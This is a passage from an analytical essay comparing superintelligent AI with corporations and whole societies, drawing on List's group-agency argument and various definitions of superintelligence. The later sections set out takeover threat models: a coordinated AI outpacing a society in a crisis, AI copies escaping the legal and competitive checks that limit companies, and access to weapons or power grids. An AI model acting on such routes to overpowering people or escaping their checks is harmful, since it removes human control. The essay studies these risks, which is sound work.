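The gains still shrink quickly, as Miles says. A mind whose ordinary ideas had a quality of 230 would usually beat the best single suggestion from everyone on Earth. The model also overestimates groups, because people's ideas are correlated and a group may not recognize its best one. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, a commentator thought it was a mistake. Miles credits the move with practically winning the game, and doubts that a committee of Go players would have chosen it even if someone had suggested it.

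However, each person in the model has only one idea, and nobody can improve on anyone else's. Miles concludes that a group will never think of something that no human could, but cumulative culture regularly produces such things, including modern rockets, which no individual could have invented from scratch. A group can also test ideas it can't judge in advance, for example by launching the rocket, although finding a bad design this way is expensive.

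Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that corporations lack unity. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of being sued personally, and there are things employees won't do to keep their company alive. A company also can't redesign its employees' brains, and attempts to improve its decision-making often just add bureaucracy. On this view, corporate strategy should be worse than what the smartest employee could devise, as in the chess match between Kasparov and the world, which Miles also mentions.

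These comparisons assume a company staffed only by people, as Miles states. A company that runs thousands of AI agents can react quickly, copy the best ones and replace them with improved versions. As companies hand more of their thinking to AI, whether the corporation or its AI counts as the superintelligence may become just a question of labeling.

### Can a group have a mind of its own?

Bostrom's first reason for excluding companies was that they are not intellects. The philosopher Christian List, partly in work with Philip Pettit, argues that some organized groups are agents because they form views about the world, have goals, and act on both fairly consistently.

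His argument draws on a problem with voting. Suppose three directors agree that they should open a factory only if demand is strong and the site is safe.

| | Is demand strong? | Is the site safe? | Open the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. To act sensibly, the board has to overrule a majority on something. It could vote only on demand and safety and accept what follows, in which case the company would open the factory even though two of its three directors oppose this. The decision still depends on the directors' views, but nobody can work it out just by counting how many of them favour the factory.

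This is a good reason to treat a well-run company as an agent. Miles also thinks corporations are more or less agents, but warns that their real goals differ from their stated ones. Evans and colleagues say that a corporation or state acts with a collective agency that no member can fully control. A state with a working government can pass List's test because it has procedures for making decisions and carrying them out. Humanity as a whole and the scientific community have no such procedures, so neither is an agent in this sense, however much knowledge it holds.

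A group can be an agent without being superintelligent. If List is right, Bostrom's first objection to companies fails, but companies still do many things worse than one person. A society also doesn't have to be an agent to be a useful standard of comparison. We can compare an AI with everything the scientific community discovered in a decade, even though that community never decided anything as a group.

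### What an AI has to exceed, and for what

Definitions of superintelligence differ on whether an AI must exceed a whole society. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large groups, as do Yudkowsky and Soares when they use the word strictly, while Good compares it with individuals, as do Morris and colleagues. Two forecasters who predict superintelligence in 2030 may therefore disagree greatly about what will happen. A forecast is much easier to check if it names the people the AI has to beat, the tools those people may use, and how long they have.

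An AI can start improving itself without exceeding a whole society. If it takes over routine programming that fills 30% of AI researchers' time, they can finish projects about 1.4 times as fast, even though it couldn't replace any of them. Genewein and colleagues think a mild form of this self-improvement is plausibly under way already, because current models help produce training data for their successors.

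Starting the loop is much easier than keeping it going. Each round of improvement has to make up for harder problems and limits on parallel research. An AI that did without people would also have to replace the factories and power stations that support it, which comes much closer to matching a whole society. Large companies already exceed individuals and have not set off an intelligence explosion, so exceeding an individual isn't enough to guarantee one.

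An AI could overpower a society without matching its total ability, because a society rarely uses all its ability against one opponent. Suppose a society could in principle bring 1,000 units of problem-solving ability to a conflict, but disagreement and delay leave only 50 available in the month that matters. A well-coordinated AI with 100 units would have the advantage. *If Anyone Builds It* takes a similar view, calling superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction.

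The example shows only that a less capable AI could win. Large companies also outperform individuals at many tasks without overpowering governments. Arbital argues that this is partly because their rivals, regulators and trading partners are made up of people who are just as fast, and because the law can punish directors personally. An AI that acted much faster than people and whose copies cooperated completely might escape most of these checks. Arbital therefore rejects the argument that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a corporation.

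A superintelligence could exceed a society at every intellectual task and still be unable to overpower it. Genewein and colleagues stress that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and mathematics would still limit it. It would also need chips and electricity, which people might control, and it might not want to take power. A less intelligent system with access to weapons or power grids could be more dangerous than a more intelligent one without that access.
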